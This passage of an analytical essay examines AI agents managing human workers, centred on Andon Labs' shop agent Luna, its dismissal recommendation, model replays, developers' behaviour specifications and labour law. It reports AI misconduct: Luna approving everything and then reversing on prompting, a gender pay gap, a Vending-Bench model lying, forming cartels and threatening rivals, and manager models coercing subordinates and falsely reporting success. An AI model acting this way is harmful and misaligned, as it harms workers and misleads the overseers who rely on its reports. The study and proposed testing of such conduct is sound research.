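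Andon Labs, not Luna, legally employs the shop's staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. Fortune quotes the company as saying that nobody's livelihood there depends on an AI's judgement alone, "for now". Staff therefore have a human employer to complain to. But Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that Andon's managers intervene only if the agent makes an illegal or unethical decision. An unpopular rota is usually neither, so Luna could have the final say on a complaint about one. The store page archived in *On Running a Real Business*, written in Luna's voice, similarly describes the agent as turning to staff or "the Board" for physical tasks but making day-to-day decisions itself.

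### Leave, lateness and pay

Andon's first report covers about four months of management in both businesses. *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), a summary of the report in the newsletter LobsterBlog, says the two agents approved every request for leave, including seven made with less than 48 hours' notice that left the store closed. It says they also forgave all 27 late arrivals without a warning. TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised The Decoder's coverage, gives the number of leave requests as 26.

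The agents paid above market rates and agreed to more when people asked. Luna once offered to send an employee money through the payment app Venmo, although it had no account. It also agreed when an employee saving for a car asked to work all 31 days of May. LobsterBlog says this broke California labour law, while TechFeed says it may have, and that Andon, as the employer, would be liable. Luna later wrote: "I was optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one."

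The employee wanted those shifts, so nobody at the shop had an obvious reason to object. Limits on consecutive working days exist partly because people who need money will agree to work too much. An AI manager that treats consent as enough will break these limits whenever somebody asks it to.

Luna also paid women $2 an hour less than the man it hired, according to SUCCESS, a business magazine. That comes to about $4,000 a year for a full-time job. The magazine gives no reason. The gap could have arisen because Luna gave more to those who asked, but nothing published shows that it did. A woman in the shop could have discovered the gap only by comparing pay with her colleagues, and her complaint would then have been about a pattern in how Luna paid its staff.

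SUCCESS also describes a case in which Luna was strict. Luna reviewed security footage, saw an employee looking at a phone during a quiet hour when there was nothing to do, and added a rule to the staff handbook. It forgave lateness, which had to be counted over weeks, whereas the footage gave it something specific to react to.

Other failures unintentionally made work harder. The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask if anyone could come in. In June, two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy something while Luna was offline. The employee on duty had to turn them away because staff had no authority to take any payment, and only Luna could fix that. The visitors then spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, which sometimes did not reply.

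Andon's chief executive, Lukas Petersson, blamed the shop's losses on Luna's leniency and poor business sense. The balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,186 after five months. But The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* gives the rent as $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months. If Andon charged rent to the same balance, it would account for nearly all of the fall. Closing the store so that people could take leave must have reduced sales, but the published figures don't show by how much.

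### How Luna came to recommend a dismissal

On 14 August 2026 Andon announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee, which Andon believed was a first for an AI manager. Perrigo (2026) reported the story in TIME the same day, in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, including one when they were working alone and the shop opened 68 minutes late.

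Luna had written a policy on lateness six days before hiring this person. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. Someone who is late for three-quarters of their shifts would be late a third time by about the fourth shift. But Luna no longer had the handbook in its memory. TechFeed reports that Luna formally recorded six of the 17 late arrivals and let the other 11 pass.

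Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, reports that Luna approved a snack run on the company card and then changed its mind, but the employee bought the snacks anyway. Luna also once told the employee to "STOP" because going out would have left the store unattended.

Andon's staff eventually asked Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and to consider whether the employee was the right fit. Luna found the policy but proposed only a warning. The staff replied that there had already been several formal conversations, including written warnings. Luna then went through the whole history and recommended dismissal, with a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. People at Andon reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

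Reports conflict on whether Luna had already warned the employee. The Next Web and Ynetnews describe months of progressive warnings and extra training, but Andon's first report counted no warnings for any of the 27 late arrivals. The two accounts cover much of the same period, so different dates probably don't explain the conflict. A person at Andon may have given the warnings, or "warning" may mean different things in the reports, such as a friendly reminder and a formal letter. If nobody had issued a written warning, Luna's recommendation to dismiss the employee rested partly on a mistake, because Luna made it only after hearing that warnings had failed. The employee, after hearing that lateness was no problem, would also have lost the job without the written warning that the handbook promised.

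Andon's role is also hard to reconcile with its policy of intervening only over illegal or unethical decisions. Luna's tolerance of lateness was neither, yet Andon prompted it to reconsider. This was reasonable for an employer whose shop kept opening late, but it means Luna's leniency lasted only until Andon questioned it.

The sources also disagree about which model ran the shop. The Star and TechFeed name Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, while The Next Web names Anthropic's earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an automatically generated summary from April, mentions models from both Anthropic and Google. A photograph of the shop's tablet in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2 December) shows the name Claude Fable 5.2. Andon has evidently changed the model at least once. Opus 4.8 is the most likely candidate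 for the dismissal, since two reports based on Andon's August account name it, and Sonnet 4.6 may have run the shop earlier.

### The same decision with other models

Changing the underlying model can change an AI manager's decisions, even if its name and handbook stay the same. Andon replayed the dismissal three times with each of seven models. Four recommended dismissal every time, and more capable models recommended it more consistently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never recommended it, and Andon did not explain why.

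With only three runs per model, the replays are enough to show that models differ, but not to rank them precisely. A model that recommends dismissal 80 per cent of the time has only about an even chance of recommending it in all three runs, and one that recommends it 20 per cent of the time has the same chance of never recommending it.

Andon also tried GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, after someone on X predicted that it would not dismiss the employee. It dismissed the employee in 20 per cent of runs. Critics had accused GPT-4o of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users whatever they say. TechFeed points out that the result fits this reputation but does not prove that sycophancy caused it.

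In separate scenarios that pitted employees' interests against those of the business, the Chinese model GLM 5.2 sided with employees 63 per cent of the time, according to LobsterBlog. GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the business 74 per cent of the time. If both models faced the same scenarios, they must have disagreed in at least 37 per cent of them. A deployer that switches models to save money could therefore change the outcomes of its workers' complaints without changing any workplace rules. The percentages don't measure which model was right, because an employee's request can be reasonable or unreasonable.

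### Why an agent can grant every request and still not answer a complaint

The agent can settle a request for leave on a given date with one reply. A standing complaint, such as the pickers' claim that picking 120 items an hour is injuring them, takes more work. The agent has to remember the complaint after the conversation ends, connect it with later injury reports, compare it with the current rule and then change the rule, perhaps weeks later and without a reminder.

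This is difficult for language-model agents partly because of how their memory works. The model keeps nothing from one session to the next. The software around it saves notes and puts some of them back into the text that the model reads before it acts. A saved note has no effect unless the software retrieves it. Luna's handbook had apparently been saved but not retrieved, since the agent found it once Andon asked for a search. TechFeed reports that Andon considers current agents good at following direct instructions but poor at retaining knowledge over long periods and at acting unprompted.

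Luna treated each late arrival as a separate event, sending a friendly reply or none at all, and considered the pattern only when a person told it to. In the same way, an agent could miss a pattern that hurts employees. If one picker writes on Monday about a sore shoulder and gets an extra break, and another does the same on Thursday, the agent has granted both requests but left the target at 120.

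Granting individual requests can make the problem the group shares worse. Suppose the warehouse has to pick 7,200 items an hour, which is 120 for each of the 60 pickers. If the AI manager gives six pickers the day off and the workload stays the same, the other 54 have to pick about 133 an hour. The six have reason to call the manager kind, and its approval rate for leave is still 100 per cent, but their colleagues will complain about the pace the next day.

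A concession to a group could also disappear, as the handbook did. If the agent agrees to return to 100 items an hour but records the agreement only in its notes, it may fail to retrieve the note and set 120 again a week later. The pickers would see a broken promise, even though the agent hadn't meant to break it.

### Judgement or agreeableness?

An AI manager that gives way to a petition may have recognised a good argument, or it may give way to almost anyone. We can tell which by checking whether it also gives way when the argument is bad.

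Anthropic's Project Vend, an earlier experiment with Andon Labs, provides some evidence. A modified version of Claude, called Claudius, ran a small shop for staff in Anthropic's office. Anthropic says that mischievous employees goaded it into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. These employees were customers, not people Claudius directed, and they were joking. But they had no authority over Claudius either, and persistence and good humour were enough to get the discounts.

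Claudius also accepted good suggestions. Anthropic lists responsiveness to customers among the things Claudius did well, and gives the example of an employee who suggested taking pre-orders for specialised items instead of only answering requests. Tungsten cubes were also a customer's idea, and they started a run of orders for "specialty metal items". Claudius's responsiveness helped it find products people wanted, but also led it to sell them too cheaply. Someone who saw only the change to pre-orders would have concluded that Claudius had good judgement.

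A second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, with revised instructions. The Next Web reports that the agent also got tools for tracking customers and stock, that revenue improved and that weeks with losses largely disappeared. The results don't show which change helped, because the model, the instructions and the tools all changed. Anthropic still found the agent worryingly naive about contracts, security threats and impostors. An agent can therefore stop losing money and still be easy to fool, which matters if somebody falsely claims to speak for 36 pickers.

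When Andon tried to replace the dismissed employee, the leading applicant had missed the first scheduled interview and had changed jobs often. Luna recommended hiring this person, and so did all seven models in all 21 replays, treating the many jobs as broad experience. When Andon reminded the models of the previous employee's behaviour, they switched to checking references first in 18 of the 21 replays.

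So the models did respond to relevant information once somebody supplied it. But Luna then failed to reach any of the referees, gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring. The models did the same in 17 of the 21 replays. Most of them had asked for references and then went ahead without any. Andon finally required one confirmed reference, and the applicant did not get the job.

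The same could happen with a safety complaint. An agent might ask the pickers or the deployer for injury records, receive nothing and carry on as if the records had been reassuring. Whether that favours the workers depends on the agent's default. In hiring, the models tended to approve, but an agent that keeps the current target by default would leave the pickers' target at 120.

Luna's change of mind over the dismissal is harder to interpret. The earlier warnings were relevant, and a careful human manager might also have moved from a warning to dismissal after learning of them. But the news came from the employer, after a leading question. Luna could also have been acting out of agreeableness, saying yes to the employee for months and then to Andon. If so, the outcome of a collective objection could depend on whether the pickers or the operations director wrote last.

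### Managers that put the goal first

Language models are not always lenient. Andon also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which models compete to earn money from vending machines. According to Gizmodo, Andon found that Claude Opus 5 made more money than any other model it had tested, but also lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds.

Opus 4.8, probably the model behind the dismissal, had done worse in the simulation than the older Opus 4.6. Andon thinks this is because Anthropic had removed training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, and says that training had encouraged dishonest dealing. Luna's leniency may therefore be partly due to this version of Claude lacking that training. The simulation had no employees, so it can't show whether a model that refuses refunds would also refuse leave. Petersson told Inc. magazine that developers increasingly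 train models "to be more ruthless and follow goals", and thought letting such models dismiss people could be dangerous.

*Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management*, by the research group Compassion in Machine Learning (CaML), describes a benchmark that tests how a manager model reacts when a subordinate refuses to complete a task. The researchers measured how far the manager went in coercing the subordinate and whether it lied about the result. Anthropic's models were the only ones that neither escalated to threats nor falsely claimed success. CaML has since tested newer models, including Opus 5, so this difference between developers may have changed.

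The subordinate in that benchmark is another AI, and a model might treat a person differently, perhaps more gently. There is also only one subordinate, so the number who refuse gives the manager no information. The measure of lying is still relevant to escalation, because a manager that hides a refusal from the people above it could also tell the deployer that the new target is working while 36 pickers are refusing to meet it. Workers would see threats and could complain to somebody else, but they might never learn of a false report.

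A simulated competition for profit and a real shop differ in many ways besides the model. In the simulation, the agent's task is to make money, and everyone it deals with is a competitor, supplier or customer. Luna's goal was also profit, but it had hired its staff, and most of their messages to it were requests. A deployer can't assume that an agent will be as lenient with a warehouse crew as it was with three shop assistants, especially once the agent has a strict hourly target.

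### What the staff thought

Accounts of working for Luna differ sharply. One employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and described Luna as "a damn near non-entity". He was one of three employees Luna had hired before the dismissal. The dismissal did not upset him, because he had found his former colleague unreliable and strange to work with. He worried more that Luna was not running the shop profitably.

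Ynetnews reports that employees found it "nauseating" and "disgusting" to have an algorithmic boss. The Hustle, summarising Inc., says that employees and Andon described the agents in both businesses as "kind, but sometimes dumb". The same person could hold both views, enjoying an easy job while disliking the idea of taking orders from software.

The comments come from too few employees to show how workers in general feel about AI managers. Journalists also sought these people out because of a dismissal, and a human employer guaranteed all of their wages. The Alibaba pickers described earlier had a more ordinary job and thought it fairer to get their lists from a machine. But their machine shared out work and could not dismiss anyone or reply to a complaint.

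The employee's worry about money suggests one reason staff might object to a lenient manager. If the shop keeps losing money, Andon may close it, and everyone would lose their job, including those whose leave Luna had approved. Colleagues who arrive on time also have to cover for those who don't. A group of workers could reasonably petition for stricter rules. An AI manager that treated accommodation only as approving individual requests would struggle with such a petition, because granting it would mean refusing other requests.

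### How to test an organised objection

Neither Andon's experiments nor CaML's benchmark tested how a language-model manager responds when the people it directs object together. Researchers could test this with the fictional warehouse by giving an agent the 60 pickers' records, letting it edit the target and message the operations director, and then sending it the statement about injuries.

The researchers would independently vary how many pickers made the statement (one, six or 36) and whether the injury log supported the claim, contradicted it or contained too few cases to tell. For each of the nine combinations, they would record whether the agent continued, paused, deferred or escalated, and whether it consulted the log first.

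Suppose one agent pauses the new target in 90 per cent of runs when the log supports the pickers and in 85 per cent when the log contradicts them. A second agent pauses it in 80 and 20 per cent of runs respectively. The first pauses more often, but the evidence hardly affects its decision. The second would sometimes keep the target when the pickers were right, but its decision to pause would give the deployer much stronger evidence that the pace was dangerous.

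Researchers would need about 93 runs per combination, rather than three, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in pauses from 50 to 70 per cent at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The total of 837 runs is feasible in a simulation, and researchers could repeat them whenever the deployer changed models.

Some variations would test particular weaknesses. In one, the records would show that all 36 signatures came from crews whose members had copied their leader. An agent that weighs evidence should give these signatures less weight than separate injury reports from 36 people. In another, the operations director would ask to return the target to 120 without giving any new facts. An agent that had paused because of the injury log should keep the pause, or ask the director for a decision and a reason. If it simply complied, it had probably paused out of agreeableness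 too. The director has authority to overrule the agent, so the researchers would have to distinguish obeying a clear order from changing its assessment of the danger.

A third variation would continue for several simulated weeks and hundreds of routine messages after a concession, to see whether the lower target was still in place. Luna's handbook suggests that agents might do worst on this variation.

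Models that play pickers don't get sore or tired, and they may write more politely than tired people do. A later trial would therefore need paid volunteers doing real but safe work, with a human employer who guaranteed their wages and could stop the agent at any time. It should also record what the volunteers did after the agent answered them. Some might accept a well-explained refusal, while others might stop writing to the agent and complain to the employer.

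## Whose wishes should an AI manager follow when workers and the deployer disagree?

Luna agreed with its staff for months and then with Andon Labs, so it showed no consistent policy on who was in charge. An AI manager needs such a policy in case the operations director wants to keep the pickers' target at 120 despite their petition. Three companies that build language models have published rules on how a model should treat the people around it. The rules mostly favour the director, but they also limit what the director can make an AI manager do to the pickers.

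### What the developers' rules imply

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. It distinguishes "principals", whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from people whose interests Claude should give weight to. The principals are Anthropic, operators (businesses and individuals that build on Claude) and users, who talk to what operators build.

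Claude should treat an operator roughly as an employee treats a fairly trusted employer. It can follow unexplained instructions if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for them, but the more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt the operator gets. When an operator and a user want different things, Claude should normally side with the operator. Exceptions include instructions that would require Claude to actively harm users, deceive them against their interests, keep them from help they urgently need, or seriously harm third parties.

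Everyone else is a non-principal. In a negotiation, for example, Anthropic says Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. Claude should treat instructions in an email or a document as information, not as commands.

Anthropic's guidance on operators and users does not cover work targets or petitions, so applying it to the warehouse requires inference. If the deployer is the operator, the director's instruction to keep the target at 120 would normally take priority over the petition, since businesses often raise targets for legitimate reasons. But because this target may be injuring people, the agent should ask for more context before enforcing it.

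OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. A developer here is a business that builds on the model, so in the warehouse it would usually be the deployer.

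Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that this chain of command is basically the same as before. The model should point out consequences that people may have overlooked, but not treat its own prediction of what they would decide on reflection as their decision. Under a new section, it should also support correction and shutdown and flag any disagreement with a decision. This suggests that an AI manager built on this model should tell the director that the pickers' claim looks credible, then usually keep the target if the director insists.

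The revision is mixed for workers like the pickers. One of the five values, care, includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected. But Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI moved the rule on controlling and communicating side effects from the root level, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, to a level that users can override. If injuries count as a side effect of a faster target, a director might be able to tell the agent to stop raising them. The Spec's rules on harm would still apply. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) committed the company to treating human safety and human rights as paramount. The revision kept that commitment, but it is too general to settle the choice between 100 and 120.

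*Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page draft on keeping humans in control, which Microsoft intends to use from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). THE Journal reports in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. This suggests that an AI manager could not bypass a safety limit to reach the target of 120. But a general commitment to human control doesn't settle the dispute over the target, because the pickers and the director are all human.

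These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models can fall short. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). Askell and Carlsmith give a similar warning about Claude.

### Is a directed worker a user?

A picker who types a complaint into the agent's chat window seems to count as a user, because Anthropic assigns that role by what someone does in the conversation, not by what kind of entity they are. The picker would then get protections that hold by default whatever the operator wants. Claude should say what it can't help with, so the picker can look for help elsewhere. It should not manipulate users with threats or false urgency, help with clearly illegal acts against them, or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

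Suppose the 36 signers instead give a paper petition to a supervisor, who scans and uploads it. They are now outside the conversation, and Claude receives their petition as a document. On a literal reading, using paper has made the pickers non-principals. Claude should still be honest with them and consider their wellbeing, but the list of protections for users no longer clearly applies.

The director's position can be just as uncertain. If the deployer bought its scheduling software from a vendor that built it on Claude, the vendor is probably the operator. The director and the pickers might then both be users, and the model would need context or the vendor's instructions to determine that only the director sets targets.

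Neither category fits a directed worker well. Anthropic wants Claude to treat a user roughly as an adult member of the public who is using a business's interface. Such a user can stop using the interface, but a picker who ignores the agent may get a warning. The constitution's passage on Claude directing others is about copies of Claude, whose replies it treats as information rather than instructions. Treating a picker's message that 120 is too fast the same way seems right as far as authority goes, but a picker, unlike a copy of Claude, can injure a shoulder.

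The most sensible reading, again an inference, treats authority and protection separately. The pickers have no authority over the target unless somebody gives it to them, but they should still have a user's protections, however their complaint arrives, because the agent gives them orders. Anthropic lets operators grant users trust up to the operator's own level, so a deployer could authorise an elected safety representative to pause a target. The agent would then be following the deployer's rules when it obeyed the representative.

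### The case for following the deployer

The case for following the deployer rests on three premises: the deployer is legally responsible, people can hold it to account, and an AI that chooses whom to obey escapes human control.

Courts make deployers pay for what their software does to workers, as a Bologna court did with Deliveroo. If the AI manager returns to 100 because the pickers asked, and the warehouse then breaks a delivery contract, the customer will sue the deployer, not the 36 signers. It would be unfair to hold a company responsible for decisions that somebody else makes.

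This gives the deployer a claim to choose among lawful options, but not to have illegal instructions followed. It can be hard to tell whether an instruction is legal. The Washington judge who ruled on the pace of work at Amazon heard six weeks of testimony first, and an agent with one warehouse's injury log is unlikely to settle that kind of question in a few minutes. But it can recognise an order to delete injury records that the law requires the company to keep.

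If the director is on leave and nobody else reads the agent's messages, the deployer is still liable for the decision, but nobody there is judging whether it is right. The instruction to keep the target at 120 then shows only what the director wanted before the petition arrived. This weakens the argument for keeping the target, but it doesn't give the pickers the director's authority.

Regulators, customers and journalists can also hold a company to account by demanding its reasons, without going to court. The signers may never meet again as a group, and nobody could make them repay a loss. But a company can be held to account only if somebody can find out what happened. Uber had staff who reviewed dismissals, yet the judges in Amsterdam lacked evidence of what those reviewers did. When a vendor, a deployer and a developer are involved, each can also blame the other two.

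If an AI manager follows the deployer because the deployer is accountable, it should keep the records needed to hold the deployer to account. An order to falsify those records undermines the reason for obeying. When the deployer is absent, a log of what the AI manager did and why at least makes it possible to hold someone accountable later.

Developers give the argument about control the most weight. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight even over its other ethical principles, because training is imperfect and a model could have bad values or mistaken beliefs that no one has noticed. An AI manager that chooses between the director and the pickers on the merits makes the final decision about whom to obey. Anyone who can influence that decision can take control of the warehouse's rules. Claudius gave way to joking customers, and a rival company could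 fake a petition by typing 36 names under it.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Claude's new constitution* raises a related worry that if developers give a system complicated goals, people can no longer treat its failure to cooperate as a clear warning sign. A director who found the target back at 100 would not know whether the agent had discovered a danger, given in to pressure or malfunctioned.

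However, this argument supports human control in general, not control by the deployer in particular. It requires people to settle in advance who may instruct the AI and who may stop it. If the deployer or the law gave a joint safety committee the power to set targets, an agent that obeyed the committee would also be under human control. The argument rules out only an AI that gives people authority on its own initiative.

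Askell and Carlsmith write that oversight does not mean blind obedience and that Claude can decline a task as an open conscientious objector. If the director orders something clearly illegal, the agent can refuse, but it should not lock the director out of the scheduling system. When nobody with authority is reachable, pausing is compatible with human control if the deployer has permitted such pauses beforehand and can reverse them.

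Switching the agent off is a poor substitute for that permission. Anthropic reasons that stopping Claude is rarely harmful. That is probably true of a chatbot, but in the warehouse, the scanners could keep showing 120 after the agent was switched off, and nothing would be reading the complaints.

### The case for giving workers a say

The pickers bear the physical strain of the new pace, not the director. Many political philosophers hold that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Robert Nozick gave a counterexample in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If four men propose to the same woman, her choice affects them all deeply, but none of them is entitled to a vote on it. An owner could similarly argue that the pace is for the warehouse's management to decide, even though it affects the pickers.

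But the pickers have to take orders from the AI manager, while the suitors take none from the woman they want to marry. In *Private Government* (2017), the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson says a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and back them with sanctions. She calls it private if the people under it have no say in how it operates and no standing to demand that it consider their interests. The warehouse fits this description if pickers can lose their jobs for missing the target of 120 and have no way to challenge it.

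An AI manager could make such a government more private, because workers can't approach software in person for an informal talk. It could also make the government less arbitrary, as the Alibaba pickers seem to have felt. But removing a supervisor's favouritism doesn't change the company's power over the rules.

The pickers agreed to be managed when they took the job, but an employment contract doesn't specify most of the orders they will later receive. Someone who took the job at 100 items an hour agreed to follow reasonable instructions, and the deployer later decided that these included picking 120. Taking the job is therefore weak evidence that a picker consented to the faster pace.

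Defenders of employers' power reply that workers can leave. The economist Tyler Cowen, in a response that Anderson's book includes, argues that competition for staff already restrains employers. Amazon's worries about losing staff in Phoenix suggest he is partly right. Anderson answers that freedom to leave doesn't change the power employers have over those who stay. She argues that Mussolini was still a dictator even though Italians could emigrate. Leaving is also much harder for some people than for others. A courier who works through three apps can switch the same evening, while a welder on a temporary visa may have to leave the country. Nor does quitting undo harm already done, such as a picker's damaged shoulder.

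Owners who have put money into the warehouse and customers waiting for parcels also have claims, and some of the other 24 pickers may want a bonus. Simply following the signers would ignore all of them. But an AI manager usually takes its goals from the deployer, so its instructions already include the owners' interests, and the customers' too whenever late parcels cost money. Those instructions may leave out the pickers' health. Giving it weight would correct that omission without giving the pickers a veto.

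Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) offers a more exact way to test whether an order has authority. Raz, a legal philosopher, argued that a person normally has authority over someone who would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following that person's directives than by judging for themselves. The directives should also be based on those reasons. If both conditions hold, the directive replaces the recipient's own weighing of the matter. For example, two people who take a quarrel to an arbitrator are supposed to act on the ruling and stop arguing.

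An AI manager's instruction about which item to pick next passes this test easily, because the software has the location of every item and the picker doesn't. A target calculated only from output does worse, because it leaves out avoiding injury, which is one of the weightiest reasons a picker has. The same software can therefore have authority over the route but not over the pace. Raz thought that the extent of an authority could vary with the subject and with the person.

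A defender of the 120 target can give two sound reasons for having a common target, though neither shows that 120 is safe. Pickers who accept a wage acquire a reason to serve the company's lawful aims. Their work also needs coordination, because the packers downstream could not plan their shift if every picker chose their own speed.

Raz also distinguished clear mistakes from large ones. Suppose someone adds up a long list of whole numbers and one decimal fraction. If the total is a whole number, it is obviously wrong, even if the error is tiny, while an error of several thousand may take a complete recount to find. If people obeyed only correct orders, they would have to recheck every one and would lose the benefit of having an authority. They would lose much less by disregarding only the clearly mistaken orders. Warning a picker whose scanner has been broken since the morning is a clear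 mistake, but judging whether 120 is too fast requires the injury data.

Even if the deployer's target fails Raz's test for authority over the pickers, the 36 who signed the petition don't gain authority over the 24 who didn't. The signers would have to show that everyone does better by following the petition, and they can't show that with the petition alone.

### Reporting, explaining and refusing

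These arguments fit a middle position, in which the workers' objection gives the AI manager reasons to report the problem, explain the decision and refuse certain acts, but the manager does not have to obey it.

Reporting means telling the deployer what the pickers claim, even when the agent finds the claim weak. This is consistent with the developers' rules. As Cornelißen notes, OpenAI asks the model in its new oversight section to make errors and risks visible. A deployer might still instruct the agent not to handle complaints, perhaps because it wants a person to handle them. The agent should then at least tell the pickers that it can't pass their petition on, since they might otherwise wait weeks for an answer to a message nobody has read. Under Anthropic's rules, users are entitled to know what Claude can't help with, even if it can't say why.

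Explaining means giving the pickers the real reason for the target, or telling them that the agent can't disclose it. Askell and Carlsmith allow Claude to withhold information but ask it basically never to lie to anyone it deals with. So the agent may decline to reveal the terms of a delivery contract, but it may not justify the target with a made-up safety study.

The clearest case for refusing a deployer's instruction is when it would require deceiving workers. An agent should not tell the pickers that a human has reviewed their petition if nobody has, or falsely tell each picker that all the others have accepted the new pace. The second lie would be especially effective against a group, because people are less willing to object if they think they are alone.

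The agent should also refuse to punish lawful protest, for example by giving signers worse shifts or compiling a list of organisers. In countries where such punishment is illegal, Anthropic's bar on clearly illegal acts against users and OpenAI's emphasis on private information and applicable law both support a refusal. Where it is legal, the developers' rules are less definite, and the agent has to rely on more general principles about harm. Refusing explicit orders to retaliate is not enough, because an agent that did only that would have kept running Deliveroo's booking system.

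The other act an AI manager should refuse is hiding a known danger. Anthropic asks Claude to always provide basic safety information when human life is at risk, whatever the operator wants. That would cover a blocked fire exit but probably not a strained shoulder. Injuries of that kind fall under the limits on withholding information in ways that damage users' interests and on seriously harming third parties. If logged injuries have doubled since the target rose, an agent that tells the pickers there is no cause for concern also breaks the rule on honesty.

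With any of these refusals, the warehouse keeps running at the target of 120 and the director can still overrule the agent on everything else, so a mistaken refusal does the deployer little harm. Refusing to enforce the target at all would be much more disruptive and would need much better evidence. The agent also has to refuse openly. If it reported 120 to the director while quietly setting the scanners to 110, it would be deceiving the people who oversee it. Mowshowitz notes that the revised Model Spec also prohibits the model from getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action.

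Workers can fairly object that the middle position gives them too little. The deployer could read an honest report, approve an honest explanation and still leave the pace unchanged. The position limits what the AI manager does, and a worker who needs a lower target still depends on the deployer, a union or a regulator. But all three can do more when the records are accurate and nobody has punished the people who complained.

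### What a human middle manager can do

Companies have long given people the job of enforcing targets they did not choose, as with the uneasy Amazon supervisor in the Senate committee's report. A person in that job can sympathise with the workers, delay the order, resign or testify about it. An AI manager can do only some of these things.

Sympathy from a supervisor is informative because she works on the same floor and may take a risk by expressing it. An agent can produce kind words without taking any risk, so the pickers learn nothing about their chances from them. The agent can usefully say that the complaint is serious, what it has done with the complaint and who will decide. It should not claim to know what a ten-hour shift feels like.

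Supervisors also delay, by forgetting to issue a warning or starting a new target on Monday instead of Friday. This discretion makes bad rules more bearable, though a supervisor may use it only for friends. An AI manager should not delay secretly, because the deployer would then not know what is happening in its own warehouse. One lenient supervisor also affects perhaps 60 people, but if the same model runs 1,000 warehouses of that size, its leniency affects 60,000 and amounts to a company policy that nobody approved. If the deployer allows it, the AI manager can delay openly, for instance by telling the director that the new target will start tomorrow unless the injury report changes the decision.

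A supervisor who resigns over a target gives up her salary, which shows that she believes what she is saying. The company also has to replace her, so it has reason to take her objection seriously. An agent gives up no salary by refusing, and the deployer can switch to a more compliant model the same afternoon. An agent that stopped work altogether could also leave 60 people without instructions about a blocked aisle. The closest sensible equivalent to resigning is to refuse the particular act and continue with the rest of the work.

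An AI manager may have an advantage in giving testimony. It can record every objection, the evidence it had and the reply it received. It also has no career to protect, so it lacks one common reason for keeping bad news from the boss, though training may have given it others, such as a tendency to tell people what they want to hear. If a court or an inspector obtains those records, they could supply what the judges in Amsterdam were missing. But the deployer usually controls the records and may be able to delete them.

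A human supervisor can also go to a regulator without permission. There is a case for an AI manager doing the same when its deployer is hiding a serious danger, since the people at risk may have no other way to find out. But the AI may see only part of the situation, or someone may have given it false documents to provoke a report, and a model that makes a mistaken report at one site could do the same at every site it runs. Until there is better evidence of its judgement, it is safer for an AI manager to report outside the company only through a channel that the deployer or the law has set up in advance. It can still truthfully tell the pickers that it cannot change the target, so they know to take their complaint to a person.

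## What does the law require when workers object together?

The law seldom requires a deployer to grant what a group of workers asks for. It mostly covers how the deployer handles the objection: what it must tell the workers, whether it must consult them, who must review the decision, when it must stop using a system, and what it may not do to the people who complained.

The most detailed rules are in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, usually called the Platform Work Directive. It covers people who work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers, and many of its rules on algorithms also protect the self-employed. It doesn't cover the fictional warehouse, which is an ordinary employer with 60 pickers rather than a platform.

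Only four of the 27 member states wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and a few already met parts of the directive. Germany still had no draft bill a month before the deadline, when Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) reported in *Employees without Employers* that the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had urged the government to present one.

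The delay matters because a directive binds governments. A courier in a country that hasn't yet written it into national law generally can't sue a private platform for breaking it, although judges there must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. Governments therefore owe most of Europe's couriers the protections described below, but the couriers can't yet enforce all of them against Uber or Deliveroo.

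### Informing workers

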